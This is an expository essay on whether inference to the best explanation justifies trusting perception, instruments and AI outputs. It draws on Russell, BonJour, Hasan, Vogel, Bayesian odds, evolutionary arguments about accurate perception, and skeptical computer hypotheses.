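# Inference to the Best Explanation as a Ground for Trusting Perception, Sensors and AI Reports

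## Reliability, explanation and the gap between reports and the world

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. Doctors reason this way from symptoms to diseases. Some philosophers also use it to justify trusting the senses, arguing that the reliability of the senses best explains people's experiences. Someone deciding whether to trust an instrument or an AI system's statements can try the same form of argument.

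A woman looks at the rug and has the experience of seeing a cat. A man reads 20 °C off the thermometer on his wall. A security guard asks an AI system connected to a camera whether anyone is in the storeroom, and it outputs "The room is empty." Each of these results could have been the same if the world had been different. The woman might be dreaming. The thermometer's needle might have jammed at 20 last winter. The camera might have frozen on a picture from before somebody walked in, or the system might output "empty" whatever picture it receives. The experience, the reading and the sentence are not enough on their own to rule out these possibilities.

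### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A source is reliable when it tends to deliver true reports in the conditions in which people use it. For example, a kitchen thermometer that is reliable in an oven can be useless in a kiln. Alvin Goldman proposed a similar idea in 1979. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes him as tying basic beliefs to processes that produce more true beliefs than false ones. But a source can be right most of the time and still be uninformative. If a storeroom is empty 99 hours out of 100, a system that always outputs "empty" will be right 99% of the time, although its output carries no information about whether anyone is inside. A test of whether the system is reliable for a guard's purpose has to include the hours when someone is there.

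A source's general reliability, the truth of a particular report from it, and the existence of an external world are three separate matters. A thermometer jammed at 20 °C is unreliable but gives a true reading whenever the room happens to be at that temperature, while a good thermometer gives a false reading if somebody has just held a match to it. The existence of an external world also doesn't guarantee that beliefs about it are true. Philosophers often discuss a brain in a vat, which scientists keep alive and feed with computer-generated signals so that it has the experiences of an ordinary person walking about. The vat, the scientists and the computer are all part of an external world, but nearly everything the brain believes about its surroundings is false.

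Skeptical arguments often don't specify which claim they target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* contains a version with the premise that there is no good reason to think perceptual appearances are accurate, and raises the question of whether this means any appearance, this appearance, or appearances in general. The explanatory argument concerns appearances in general. If it works, it also gives some support to a single report, but that support can be defeated, for example by evidence that someone held a lit match under the thermometer.

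### Inference to the best explanation

You come into the kitchen and find a plate of crumbs, an open jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and you conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses a scene like this to introduce inference to the best explanation. A burglar might have stopped to eat, or the housemate might have staged the scene. Both stories also fit the evidence, but they are more contrived. The midnight snack is supported because it would, if true, explain the mess best. It does not follow logically from the mess, and you have no statistics to back it up. New evidence can also undo the conclusion. If you found a smashed window, a burglar would become the better explanation, even though the evidence in the kitchen had not changed.

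According to Cabrera's overview of the debate, *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the name seems to go back to Gilbert Harman in 1965. On Harman's account, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis.

Many writers call this inference "abduction", which can cause confusion because Charles Sanders Peirce coined that word for something else. In Peirce's abduction, someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. He thought people reason this way when they generate hypotheses, before they test them. Igor Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, points out that Peirce never mentions a *best* explanation here. Two incompatible hypotheses could therefore both pass Peirce's test, which is fine if the aim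 is only to list possible explanations. Current writers mostly use "abduction" to mean the later step of choosing among hypotheses already proposed.

Defenders of inference to the best explanation choose between explanations by ranking them on their explanatory virtues. Authors list different virtues, though Cabrera finds that the lists overlap a lot.

- Simplicity means assuming little. One power cut is a simpler explanation than twelve bulbs burning out in the same second.
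- Breadth means covering many different facts (some authors say scope, unification or consilience). The power cut also accounts for the silent fridge and the dark street.
- Depth means telling how the thing came about. "A branch brought down the line" goes deeper than "the electricity is off."
- Precision means fixing what to expect. If the upstairs circuit has tripped, the upstairs lamps should be dead and the kitchen lamp fine. "Something electrical" fixes nothing.
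- Conservatism means fitting what one already believes. When a beer goes missing from Cabrera's fridge, he infers that his wife drank it and does not consider thirsty aliens for long.
- Fruitfulness means suggesting new things to check, such as the neighbors' windows.

The virtues can conflict. The branch is a deeper explanation than the power cut alone, but it assumes more. Thomas Kuhn, who compiled one of the early lists of virtues, thought that no algorithm determines how to weigh them and that scientists weigh them differently. People may also misapply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo (2007) in which participants sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations.

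### Underdetermination and the skeptic's argument

Evidence underdetermines the truth when it fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. This is common, but one can usually do something about it. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, gives the example of a flat image that many different solid objects could have projected. An ellipse could come from a tilted coin, an elliptical disc or an egg. Three lines that meet at a point could come from the corner of a box, or from three separate rods that only appear to meet from where the viewer stands. The viewer can check by stepping to the right, because the ends of the lines will separate if they belong to rods.

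Philosophers design skeptical hypotheses so that further observation cannot rule them out. On a skeptical hypothesis, the same experiences or reports occur but are massively misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* gives a more exact definition, relative to a person and a belief: if the hypothesis were true, the person would not know the thing believed, and could not tell her situation apart from one in which she did know it. The standard example is the brain in a vat. Its usual rival is the ordinary-world hypothesis, on which lasting objects in space cause people's experiences, much as common sense supposes. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, observes that a person cannot test by experiment whether she is in the vat, because clever enough scientists could fake any result. The same problem arises for an AI system, even if it has no mind,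 since every output would stay the same if someone replaced the camera feed with a recording of an empty storeroom.

Huemer reconstructs the skeptic's reasoning in eight steps, which go roughly like this:

1. A person has justification for believing the ordinary-world hypothesis only if she has justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis.
2. She has justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis only if she has some reason against it that does not depend on experience, or her experiences are evidence against it.
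3. She has no reason against it that does not depend on experience.
4. The vat hypothesis predicts that her experiences would be just as they are.
5. If a hypothesis predicts some evidence, that evidence does not count against it.
6. So her experiences are not evidence against the vat hypothesis (from 4 and 5).
7. So she has no justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis (from 2, 3 and 6).
8. So she has no justification for believing the ordinary-world hypothesis (from 1 and 7).

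This is stronger than the complaint that nobody can be *certain* there is a cat on the rug, which wouldn't bother most people. If the argument is sound, it isn't even reasonable to believe the cat is there.

Some philosophers reject step 1. Fred Dretske argued in 1970 that a father at the zoo can know that the animals in the pen are zebras without knowing that they are not cleverly disguised mules. Defenders of the explanatory reply usually don't dispute step 1. They claim that the vat hypothesis is a bad explanation of experience, and that this makes either step 3 or step 4 false, depending on how the hypothesis is spelled out.

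### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior, $P(H)$, is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence came in. The likelihood, $P(E\mid H)$, is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true.

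Suppose a man finds an old thermometer showing 20 °C and thinks it three times as probable that it works as that it has jammed. He puts it in the fridge and the reading drops to 5. A working thermometer would do that with probability 0.9, say, and a jammed one with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds go from 3:1 to 270:1. If he had instead left it in a room heated to a steady 20 °C and checked it every hour, both hypotheses would have predicted an unbroken run of 20s about equally well. The likelihood ratio for the whole run would be about 1, and the odds would still be about 3:1 after a hundred readings, because more reports don't favour one hypothesis over another that predicts them equally well.

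The skeptic argues that experience gives people no reason to reject the hypothesis that they are brains in vats. If that hypothesis specifies that the scientists produce exactly the experiences of a normal life, it gives those experiences the highest possible probability, so experience cannot count against it. The defender of the ordinary world then has to deny step 3 and argue that the vat hypothesis has a low prior probability. If the hypothesis mentions only a brain, a vat and a computer, Huemer denies step 4. Nearly all the sequences of experience that a computer could feed to a brain would look like static, so the hypothesis gives a very low probability to experiences as orderly as the ones people have.

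### The general schema and where philosophers dispute it

William Lycan and others have set out inference to the best explanation as a schema with three premises and a conclusion. For the trustworthiness of a source, the schema becomes:

1. The source delivers a pattern of reports E.
2. The reliability of the source would explain E.
3. No rival hypothesis explains E as well.
4. So the source is probably reliable.

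In 1912, Bertrand Russell gave an argument of this kind for the external world, in which E is the order in experience. For a thermometer, E might be readings that rise every morning and fall every night.

Philosophers have disputed every step. In Lycan's version the facts must be *in need of* explanation, and people disagree about which facts are. Evelyn Adams won the New Jersey lottery in 1985 and again in 1986, and some people think this needs explaining while others call it a coincidence. Low probability cannot be the test, since any particular winner of a fair lottery was unlikely to win, and Cabrera reports that nobody has found a satisfactory general test. E must also be described without assuming what the argument is meant to establish. "The needle pointed to 20" is a fair starting point, but "The thermometer correctly registered 20" already assumes that the reading was correct.

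Premise 2 depends on an unstated assumption about the world. Huemer grants the skeptic that even perfectly accurate perception would look like noise if the world's properties changed at random. So reliable perception explains orderly experience only if the world is orderly too. Likewise, the thermometer's reliability explains a smooth daily curve only if the temperature in the room rises and falls smoothly. The hypothesis that competes with the skeptical one must therefore include both a reliable source and a world of a certain kind for it to report on.

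Premise 3 is the most disputed. James Beebe, in *The abductivist reply to skepticism*, thinks that most versions of the argument for the external world face obvious and fatal objections, but that a version relying on reasons independent of experience can avoid them. Hasan, who himself defends the explanatory reply, doubts in *A Critique of Phenomenal Explanationism* that skeptical hypotheses carry the extra theoretical commitments that Kevin McCain attributes to them. Bas van Fraassen raised an objection that doesn't depend on skeptical hypotheses. People can only compare the explanations they have thought of, so the one they choose may be merely the best of a bad lot.

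Even if all three premises are true, the step to "probably reliable" needs support. Van Fraassen regards simplicity and similar virtues as reasons to use a theory, but not necessarily to believe it. Other critics suspect circularity, as when a driver checks an untested speedometer against its own readings. An explanation can also be more probable than each of its rivals and still be improbable. If reliability has a probability of 30% and seven rivals have 10% each, reliability is three times as likely as any rival but still probably false. Hasan concedes this in a footnote and claims only that the ordinary-world hypothesis does far better than the traditional skeptical ones. Peter Lipton proposed that the best explanation must also be good enough, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction notes that there is still no criterion for "good enough".

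## The argument from orderly experience to reliable perception

The argument for trusting perception starts from the order in a person's experiences and ends with the claim that her perceptual beliefs are mostly true. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person's experiences have a complicated order that she doesn't choose.
2. That order needs an explanation.
3. Lasting objects in space would explain it, if they cause her experiences in a regular way.
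4. No rival hypothesis explains it as well.
5. So such objects probably exist and cause her experiences.
6. They explain the order only if some features of her experiences depend systematically on some features of the objects, such as their shapes and positions.
7. So her experiences are a good guide to those features, and the beliefs she bases on them are probably mostly true.

Short versions often stop at step 5, which leaves open whether perception is accurate.

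### Russell's cat

Bertrand Russell argued for the first five steps in *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. He used the word "sense-data" for the colors, shapes, sounds and feelings of hardness that people are immediately aware of. He thought people are certain of their sense-data, and he asked whether sense-data are signs of anything else.

Russell doesn't allow a person to defend her perception by appealing to other people who see the same things. If ten people at a dinner table all reported a tablecloth, it would be odd if there were no tablecloth. But each diner knows about the other nine only because she sees and hears them, so if she doubts that sights and sounds are signs of objects, she can't count the others as witnesses. Her evidence has to come from her own experiences.

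Russell considers a cat that an observer sees in one corner of a room and later in another. If the cat is real, it walked across while the observer was looking elsewhere. If it is only a set of sense-data, it stopped existing when she looked away and began existing again in a new place. The cat also gets hungrier between meals, which is hard to explain if it doesn't exist while unobserved. Russell adds that patches of color can't be hungry at all, and he concludes that the hypothesis of a real cat is simpler.

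The cat example works well against someone who thinks there is nothing behind the sense-data. It is weaker against the hypothesis that all of life is a dream, because a dreaming mind could keep track of when the cat last ate. Russell answers that waking life suggests the contents of dreams, and that science can partly explain dreams if there is a physical world. This doesn't help much, because the skeptic hasn't granted that there is one. Russell himself called the argument "less strong than we could wish." Carter, in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, notes that Russell soon moved to a very different view of perception. By 1914 he was trying to construct physical objects out of sense-data instead of inferring them.

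### BonJour's matchbox and the gaps in experience

The cat example does illustrate that objects go on existing and changing while nobody experiences them. Laurence BonJour developed this point further. In his own example, from a 2003 text that Hasan quotes, someone looks at a matchbox close up and from different angles. For each side of the box, she experiences a flat shape that changes more or less continuously as the angle changes, and she often experiences two or three of these shapes joined at their edges. BonJour thinks a crucial question is what entitles her to treat such different experiences as appearances of one object. He answers that the shapes are "perspectival distortions" of one another, but he doesn't define the phrase.

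In an article on perception for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour describes the same kind of order on a larger scale. Experiences come in repeatable sequences that he calls "sensory routes." A woman who walks from her kitchen through the hall to the front door has one such sequence, and she has it in reverse when she walks back. Routes also cross, so she can return to where she started by a different route. A natural explanation is that she is moving through a space full of objects and perceives only the ones nearby.

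The sequences also have gaps, so a rule that mentions only experiences, such as "hall experiences follow kitchen experiences, and front-door experiences follow those," does not always hold. It fails whenever the woman shuts her eyes, turns her head or walks through the hall with the light off, even though the front-door experiences still come at the end. BonJour argues that the order in experience needs an explanation, but that it is too incomplete to belong to the experiences themselves. A real hall that she perceives only some of the time would explain both the order and the gaps.

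This evidence is more specific than what John Locke offered in the seventeenth century. Locke pointed out that people don't choose their experiences and that the experiences cohere. BonJour observes that a god who causes experiences directly could explain both facts equally well. He also concedes that a god or a computer with a complete model of a spatial world could reproduce the routes and the gaps, so step 4 needs its own argument.

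### How a series of views narrows down the shapes

Hasan supplies the geometry that BonJour left out. A perspectival projection is the flat image that an object would form on a window between it and the viewer. Straight lines run from the object's edges and markings to a single point, the viewer's eye, and the pattern they make where they cross the window is the image. Geometry alone determines the image from the object's shape and the eye's position, so a person can work out what images a cube or a disc would give without assuming that any cubes or discs exist.

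In these terms, BonJour's changing shapes are projections of rectangles from slightly different angles, and the places where the shapes join are projections of the box's edges and corners.

Working backwards from the image to the object is harder, because many shapes fit the same image. Hasan's claim is that a series of images from different positions rules out most of the shapes that fit any one of them. Here is a made-up case with numbers. The viewer sees an ellipse half as tall as it is wide. It might come from a round coin lying flat on a table, if she is looking from 30° above the tabletop. It might come from an oval disc that faces her directly. Or it might come from an egg-shaped pebble, twice as long as it is thick, that lies across her line of sight. She then raises her head until she is looking from 60° above the tabletop. If she is far enough away that only the direction of view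 matters, the three objects would give these images:

| Object | Height ÷ width, first view | Height ÷ width, second view |
|---|---|---|
| Round coin lying flat | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Oval disc facing the first position | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Egg-shaped pebble lying crosswise | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the ellipse widens to 0.87, that rules out the disc and the pebble. Some odder shapes would fit both views, but they would also have to fit the third and fourth.

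Hasan also compares how often a shape would give each kind of image. A disc looks circular from straight in front and like a line from the edge, but it looks elliptical from most directions. For a distant viewer, the short axis of the image divided by the long axis is |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the line of sight and a line perpendicular to the disc. If the viewing direction is picked at random, this ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So the disc looks nearly circular (a ratio above 0.95) from 5% of directions, nearly like a line (below 0.05) from another 5%, and clearly elliptical from the remaining 90%.

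These proportions can serve as likelihoods in Bayes's rule. A ball looks circular from every direction. Suppose someone sees a near-perfect circle from two unrelated directions. The probability of this is 1 if the object is a ball and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if it is a disc, so the two views multiply the odds in favor of the ball by 400. Two views from almost the same spot would raise the odds much less, since a disc that looks circular from one would also look circular from the other.

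Another of Hasan's examples is the view from a moving train. Shapes low in the visual field rush past, while shapes near the horizon hardly move. The fast shapes also tend to be larger, and they cover the slower ones. He explains all this by supposing that the viewer is moving sideways past objects at different distances.

A tree directly beside the train crosses the viewer's line of sight at *v*/*d* radians per second, where *v* is the train's speed and *d* is the distance to the tree. At 30 meters per second, a tree 10 meters away moves at about 170° per second and a tree 100 meters away at about 17°. If the trees are the same height, the farther one's image on the window is a tenth as tall. The nearer tree also blocks the view of the farther one. One difference in distance therefore explains the differences in speed and size as well as the overlap. Without the distances, we would have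 to accept three separate regularities about patches of color. Hasan's reply to the hypothesis that a computer produces the same images relies on this kind of unified explanation.

### From causes to accuracy

An object can cause an experience that is no guide to it. Russell mentions that a banging door might cause a sleeper to dream of a naval battle. A person who trusted the dream would be wrong about nearly everything.

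Hasan therefore includes a second claim in the ordinary-world hypothesis, which he calls the "projections hypothesis": objects produce projections roughly according to the laws of Euclidean geometry, and experience copies these projections with some distortion. The explanations of the ellipse and the view from the train depend on this claim. If a coin caused a random image each time somebody looked at it, it would still cause the images, but it would not explain the order in experience. Anyone who accepts objects because they explain that order must also accept that experience is somewhat accurate.

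How much accuracy the argument supports depends on what the explanation needs. In his next chapter, *The Nature of Matter*, Russell argues that people can learn how objects are arranged in space but not what they are like in themselves. When a regiment marches along a road, its outline looks different from each side, but the men appear in the same order from everywhere, so he takes the order to be real. If one house looks nearer than another, a person walking along the road will reach it sooner.

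The argument supports the senses about shape, order and relative position, but about color only to the extent that differences in apparent color go with differences in the objects. The color a person sees depends on the light that reaches her eye, which haze or a strong reflection can change. Supposing that the object itself has that color doesn't help explain why she sees it. So if one thing looks blue and another looks red, Russell allows her to infer that the two differ in some way, but not that either has the color it appears to have. BonJour agrees in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we are justified in giving material objects a property only if explaining some part of experience requires it. Light also takes time to arrive, so a person sees the sun as it was about eight minutes ago, and her experience would be the same if it had vanished since then.

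The argument has one more gap, between informative experiences and true beliefs. Someone could have excellent images of coins and misread them all by taking every ellipse for an oval object. Her beliefs will be mostly true only if she takes each coin to have the shape that accounts for the whole series of images. Most people seem to do this, since they take a coin to be round even when they see it from an angle. But that is a fact about people that the geometry of projections doesn't establish.

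### Do people make the inference?

In a 2009 book, the philosopher Ernest Sosa raised two challenges to arguments of this kind. Carter thinks the second one defeats the attempt to base perceptual knowledge on inference from experience.

Sosa first asks whether defenders of the argument mean that people actually infer from their experiences that there is a hand in front of them, or only that they could. If they only could, he thinks ordinary beliefs are like someone's guess that a theorem is true. She might be able to prove the theorem after a lot of hard thought, but she hasn't, and her guess isn't knowledge.

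Russell would agree that people don't arrive at the belief by argument. He called it instinctive, and held that a person should reject an instinctive belief only if it clashes with others. Carter supposes, for the sake of argument, that people make the inference implicitly or subconsciously. He also raises, but sets aside, a distinction between having good grounds for a belief and basing the belief on them. Sosa's challenge might show only that ordinary perceivers don't base their belief on such grounds.

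The guessed theorem isn't a very close analogy, though, because the guesser would make the same guess whether or not a proof existed, while perceptual beliefs change when the pattern of experience changes. A viewer who thinks she is looking at the corner of a box will stop thinking so if the three lines separate when she steps to the side. Some process in her is sensitive to the evidence that the argument uses, even if she could never state the argument. Whether this is enough for knowledge depends on whether a person has to be able to give her reasons, which philosophers dispute. Hasan finds it plausible that ordinary people have something close to the justification he describes, but he doesn't try to show that they do. Someone who has worked through the argument can base her trust in perception on it from then on, so Sosa's first challenge doesn't apply to her.

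### Are the data too thin or too rich?

Sosa's second challenge concerns step 1. The data must not presuppose an external world, which rules out "I saw the coin from the left." But the ordinary-world hypothesis also has to be testable, and simpler than alternatives such as George Berkeley's, on which God causes experiences directly. Sosa argues that this requires data that include correlations. He doubts that a person can get these from beliefs about her own experience alone, especially if she accepts G. E. Moore's restrictions and uses only introspection of her present experience and direct recall of earlier ones. If he is right, any data rich enough to support the inference already contain part of its conclusion.

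Carter applies this to arguments from geometry. Suppose someone says that the sense-data of flat things never appear to roll because the things are flat and flat objects don't roll. Carter says she can find this convincing only if she already understands flatness and rolling as properties of objects in space, and that it is unclear how she could learn these concepts from patterns in sense-data.

But understanding a concept is different from assuming that something falls under it. A person can know what a unicorn would be, and look for its hoofprints, without assuming that unicorns exist. Carter himself says in a note that merely having beliefs about an external reality isn't enough to presuppose it in the objectionable way. And if nobody could acquire the concept of rolling without having encountered real objects, her having the concept would be evidence that real objects exist.

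One can also describe fairly rich data in neutral terms. "The large patches low in my visual field cross it fastest, and they cover up the small slow ones above them" states a correlation without mentioning trees, a train or movement through physical space. Some philosophers think talk of sense-data is confused. Warren argues in *The Sense-Data Language and External World Skepticism* that such talk can be freed of its faults, which would let a defender of the argument describe her starting point this way.

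Memory is a more serious problem. A single image fits too many shapes, so the argument needs a series of images, and a person has to remember all but the latest. Turning a matchbox over takes a few seconds, and Moore's restrictions let her recall earlier experiences directly. But BonJour's sensory routes can take hours, and to notice that a route repeats she may have to compare today's walk with last week's. The argument therefore assumes that people remember their experiences fairly accurately. Hasan says he is addressing only a "domestic" skeptic, who accepts inference to the best explanation and accepts that people have access to the spatial content of their experiences, but this skeptic will also have to accept the assumption about memory.

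Carter instead thinks that perceptual knowledge doesn't rest on inference from experience, and he uses Sosa's distinction between "animal" and "reflective" knowledge to give explanation a different role. A person has animal knowledge when her belief is correct because she used a reliable ability, even if she has no opinion about that ability. She has reflective knowledge when she also knows that the source of the belief is reliable.

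On this view, a woman already knows many things through perception, and they fit together with one another and with her experiences. The reliability of her senses best explains how she came to know them. Her data are now facts about the world, a much richer starting point than sense-data. Carter thinks that, given these data, reliability is a better explanation than even the hypothesis that somebody recently put her brain in a vat. That seems right if she has the data. A skeptic about perception won't grant them, and Carter also has to answer the charge that the argument relies on perception to show that perception is reliable.

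### The argument from success

The second form of the argument starts from the fact that people use perception to make predictions and get what they want, and mostly succeed. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup on a table with room for a hundred cups. If where the cup appears to be were unrelated to where it is, she would find it about once in a hundred tries, and her chance of finding it ten times in a row would be 10⁻²⁰. If her vision is right about the cup's position 95% of the time, that chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So ten successes in a row are very strong evidence that vision is accurate rather than unrelated to the facts.

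Success tests beliefs as well as experiences. A woman who took every elliptical image for an oval object would soon reach for an oval dish and pick up a round plate. The argument from success therefore usefully adds to the geometry, which couldn't show that people read their images correctly. William Alston objected that people find out whether they have succeeded by looking and feeling, which raises the circularity problem again. Another objection is that even if people do succeed, accuracy isn't the best explanation of their success.

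### Does evolution favor accurate perception?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman rejects the idea that natural selection should have made perception accurate. On his interface theory, perception hides whatever is irrelevant to an animal's aims, and what the animal experiences need not resemble what is there. Many people would instead expect evolution to support the argument from success, because animals that see the world accurately should find more food and avoid more predators.

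Hoffman and his colleagues simulated evolution to test whether it favors accurate perception. According to *Scientists in silico?* (2017), they wrote fitness functions, which specify how well a strategy serves survival and reproduction, and fed them into Monte Carlo simulations, which use random draws to play out evolutionary games between strategies. They found that strategies tuned to usefulness could drive accurate perception to extinction.

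A made-up example shows how this can happen. A creature needs salt and has to choose between two random pieces of food. Each piece contains between 0 and 100 units of salt, with every amount equally likely. The best amount is 50 units, which is worth 50 points, and the value falls by one point for each unit above or below that. The creature can have only two kinds of experience.

Suppose one type of creature has one experience for amounts of salt below 50 and another for amounts above 50. It can accurately tell which range a food falls in, but food in either range is worth 25 points on average, so this doesn't help it choose. A second type has one experience for amounts between 25 and 75 and another for all other amounts. It can't tell very salty food from food with no salt, but it averages 31.25 points per choice compared with the first type's 25, so it would probably take over the population.

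The first creature loses because it has only two experiences. If it could register the exact amount of salt without a penalty, it could work out the value of every piece of food and would never do worse than its competitor. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) notes that the evolutionary model Mark, Marion and Hoffman published in 2010 also penalized more accurate perception. The 2014 paper's own model had no such penalty, and inaccurate representations could still win in games where they encouraged agents to cooperate. This is a counterexample to the idea that accuracy is always an advantage, but errors that help by making agents cooperate are weak evidence about how animals see the shapes and positions of things.

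In 2021 Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues published a proof in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) summarizes it as showing that, in an evolutionary game, "fitness-first" animals, which use their senses only to get the highest payoff, always outcompete "truth-first" animals, which use them to build the most likely model of their surroundings.

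Another invented case shows why. Given what an animal can see of a mushroom, there is a 40% chance that it is wholesome (worth 5 points), a 30% chance that it is mildly poisonous (−5) and a 30% chance that it is very poisonous (−20). An animal that settles on the most likely possibility will eat it and lose 5.5 points on average, while one that considers only the expected payoff will leave it alone.

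However, an animal that kept track of all three possibilities and their probabilities would also leave the mushroom alone. It would have an accurate model of its surroundings and of what it doesn't know. So the example counts against settling on a single best guess, not against having an accurate model. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* makes a related objection to the proof. Choosing the best action sometimes requires an animal to build a model of reality with Bayes's rule, and the paper concludes that vision is one of those cases.

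The salt example is also limited because the creature only ever wants one thing. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) cites two papers whose titles state results against Hoffman's view. *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez, 2019) offers a family of counterexamples to the interface theory. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations and concluded that "flexible goals require that inflexible perceptual systems produce veridical representations." An inflexible system here is one that gives an animal the same experience of a thing whatever the animal currently wants to do with it.

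The salt-eating creatures also illustrate this. Suppose that on some days they are so short of salt that more is always better, and a piece of food is worth one point per unit of salt. The creature that did well before now does no better than chance, because both of its kinds of food average 50 points. The creature that distinguishes less from more averages 62.5 points per choice.

A creature that has to use the same experiences on both sorts of day can do well with four, one each for salt amounts of 0–25, 25–50, 50–75 and 75–100. It then does at least as well on each sort of day as the creature that specializes in that sort. The four ordered bands also record the amount of salt more accurately than either specialist's experiences did. Additional goals would tend to divide the scale further.

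The objection from evolution is strongest where an animal uses a feature for only one purpose. People use shape and position for almost everything they do with objects, including picking them up, throwing them, stacking them and avoiding them. They use sweetness mostly to decide what to eat. The argument from success should therefore be strongest for shape and position, which are also the features that the argument from orderly experience supports best. It is weaker for tastes and smells, which might be useful just by marking things as good or bad to eat.

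## Skeptical explanations that fit the same experience

Russell's hungry cat and BonJour's gaps in experience are evidence against the view that nothing lies behind a person's sense-data. They don't help against a skeptic who agrees that lasting things cause her experiences, in exactly the pattern common sense supposes, and denies only that those things are cats, halls and front doors. This skeptic proposes an isomorphic skeptical hypothesis, which keeps the causal structure of the ordinary-world hypothesis but replaces each object with something else.

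A skeptic can construct a rival explanation by taking the objects and events that explain experience on the ordinary-world hypothesis and replacing each with something else, while keeping the causal connections between them. Hasan explains that this works because causal connections are contingent, a point that goes back to David Hume. Reasoning alone can't rule out that something utterly unlike a cat causes the experience of seeing one.

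### A computer with a file for every object

Jonathan Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, followed this recipe with a computer. Suppose a woman seems to see a hyacinth beside her front door. On the ordinary-world hypothesis, a hyacinth is there, while on the computer hypothesis, part of a disk holds a file about a hyacinth. The plant's place beside the door also needs a counterpart. Vogel calls this a "pseudo-location," meaning whatever physical property of the disk makes the file simulate something beside the door. It could be a magnetic pattern that encodes three coordinates, and it isn't itself beside any door.

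The causes in the room also have counterparts in the computer. In an ordinary room, wind from the window cools the woman's arm and lifts a sheet of paper off the desk, and she sees the paper move. In the computer, a wind program gives her the feeling of cool air and activates a paper program, which gives her the experience of seeing the paper move.

Russell's cat is easy to add. Its file can contain a hunger value that rises every hour, whether or not the woman is having any cat experiences, and a pseudo-location that passes through intermediate values while she looks elsewhere. The file still exists when she turns her head, so Russell's complaint about cats that spring into being in a new place doesn't apply. According to Carter, Vogel concedes that simplicity can't decide between the two hypotheses if it depends only on structure, because they have the same structure.

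The skeptic might even claim to have the simpler hypothesis, since one computer or one demon seems simpler than billions of objects. Hasan replies that the demon would need a separate idea for every object and every moving part that helps to explain experience. The skeptic's hypothesis is no simpler if we count these ideas as well as the demon's mind.

Both hypotheses also make the woman's experiences equally probable, so by Bayes's rule no further experience can favor either one. A defender of the ordinary-world hypothesis has to show that it is a better explanation even though both hypotheses make the same predictions.

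### Can two things be in the same place?

Vogel thought he had found one in the nature of space. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. On the ordinary-world hypothesis, no two objects are in the same place at the same time.
2. This is a necessary truth about physical objects, so it doesn't take a law of nature to explain it.
3. The computer has to copy the pattern, so no two of its object files may have the same pseudo-location.
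4. Two files can perfectly well contain the same coordinates, just as two people's medical records can contain the same birthday.
5. So the skeptic must either add a rule that forbids this, which makes her hypothesis more complicated, or leave the pattern unexplained.
6. Either way, the ordinary-world hypothesis is the better explanation.

Video games illustrate step 4. If a programmer gives a chair and a table the same coordinates, the chair will stick out through the tabletop. Characters will walk through walls unless she writes code to detect each collision and stop them.

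Step 2 is the weak point. Carter objects that if people know that objects exclude one another, they know it from physics. Electrons are fermions, which obey the Pauli exclusion principle. Carter states the principle as a ban on sharing a location, but strictly it bans identical fermions from sharing a quantum state, so two electrons with opposite spins can share an orbital. The principle doesn't apply to bosons, such as the photons in a beam of light. Physicists learned this by experiment in the twentieth century, and someone trying to establish that there is an external world can't rely on experiments on it.

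Step 2 fails even without the physics. People can follow a story about a ghost walking through a wall, and the story doesn't seem contradictory. Hasan suggests that objects may exclude one another only because of the forces between their parts. If so, the ordinary-world hypothesis needs a law of repulsion, just as the computer hypothesis needs a rule about collisions, and neither is simpler in this respect.

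Matthew Gifford makes a different criticism in *Skepticism and elegance* (2013), arguing that Vogel ignores the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. For example, a lamp reflected in a window at night can appear to be in the same place as a bush in the garden. A truth about where objects are doesn't settle where they will seem to be, so the defender needs further laws connecting objects with experiences.

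But the skeptic also needs such laws to connect files with experiences. The gap would defeat Vogel's argument only if the defender had to assume more than the skeptic to fill it, and Hasan's account of projections already fills part of it.

### The triangle inequality

In papers from 2005 and 2008, Vogel relied on a truth about distances that doesn't depend on forces. For any three places *a*, *b* and *c*,

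$$d(a,c)\le d(a,b)+d(b,c)$$

If a desk is 3 meters from the door and the door is 4 meters from the gate, the desk can't be 20 meters from the gate. This follows from the triangle inequality, which holds in curved spaces as well as flat ones. The inequality looks much more like a necessary truth than the claim that objects can't share a place does.

A computer, however, can store any numbers as its "pseudo-distances," including 3, 4 and 20. Vogel concludes that the skeptic needs an extra regularity to exclude such combinations.

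The skeptic could reply that a necessary truth holds for the computer too, since its pseudo-distances must satisfy the inequality if it produces normal experiences. Vogel answers that this is the wrong kind of necessity. Necessarily, if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it doesn't follow that he couldn't have married. Likewise, a computer that produces normal experiences has numbers in its memory that satisfy the inequality, but those numbers could have violated it, whereas the distances between a desk, a door and a gate could not have.

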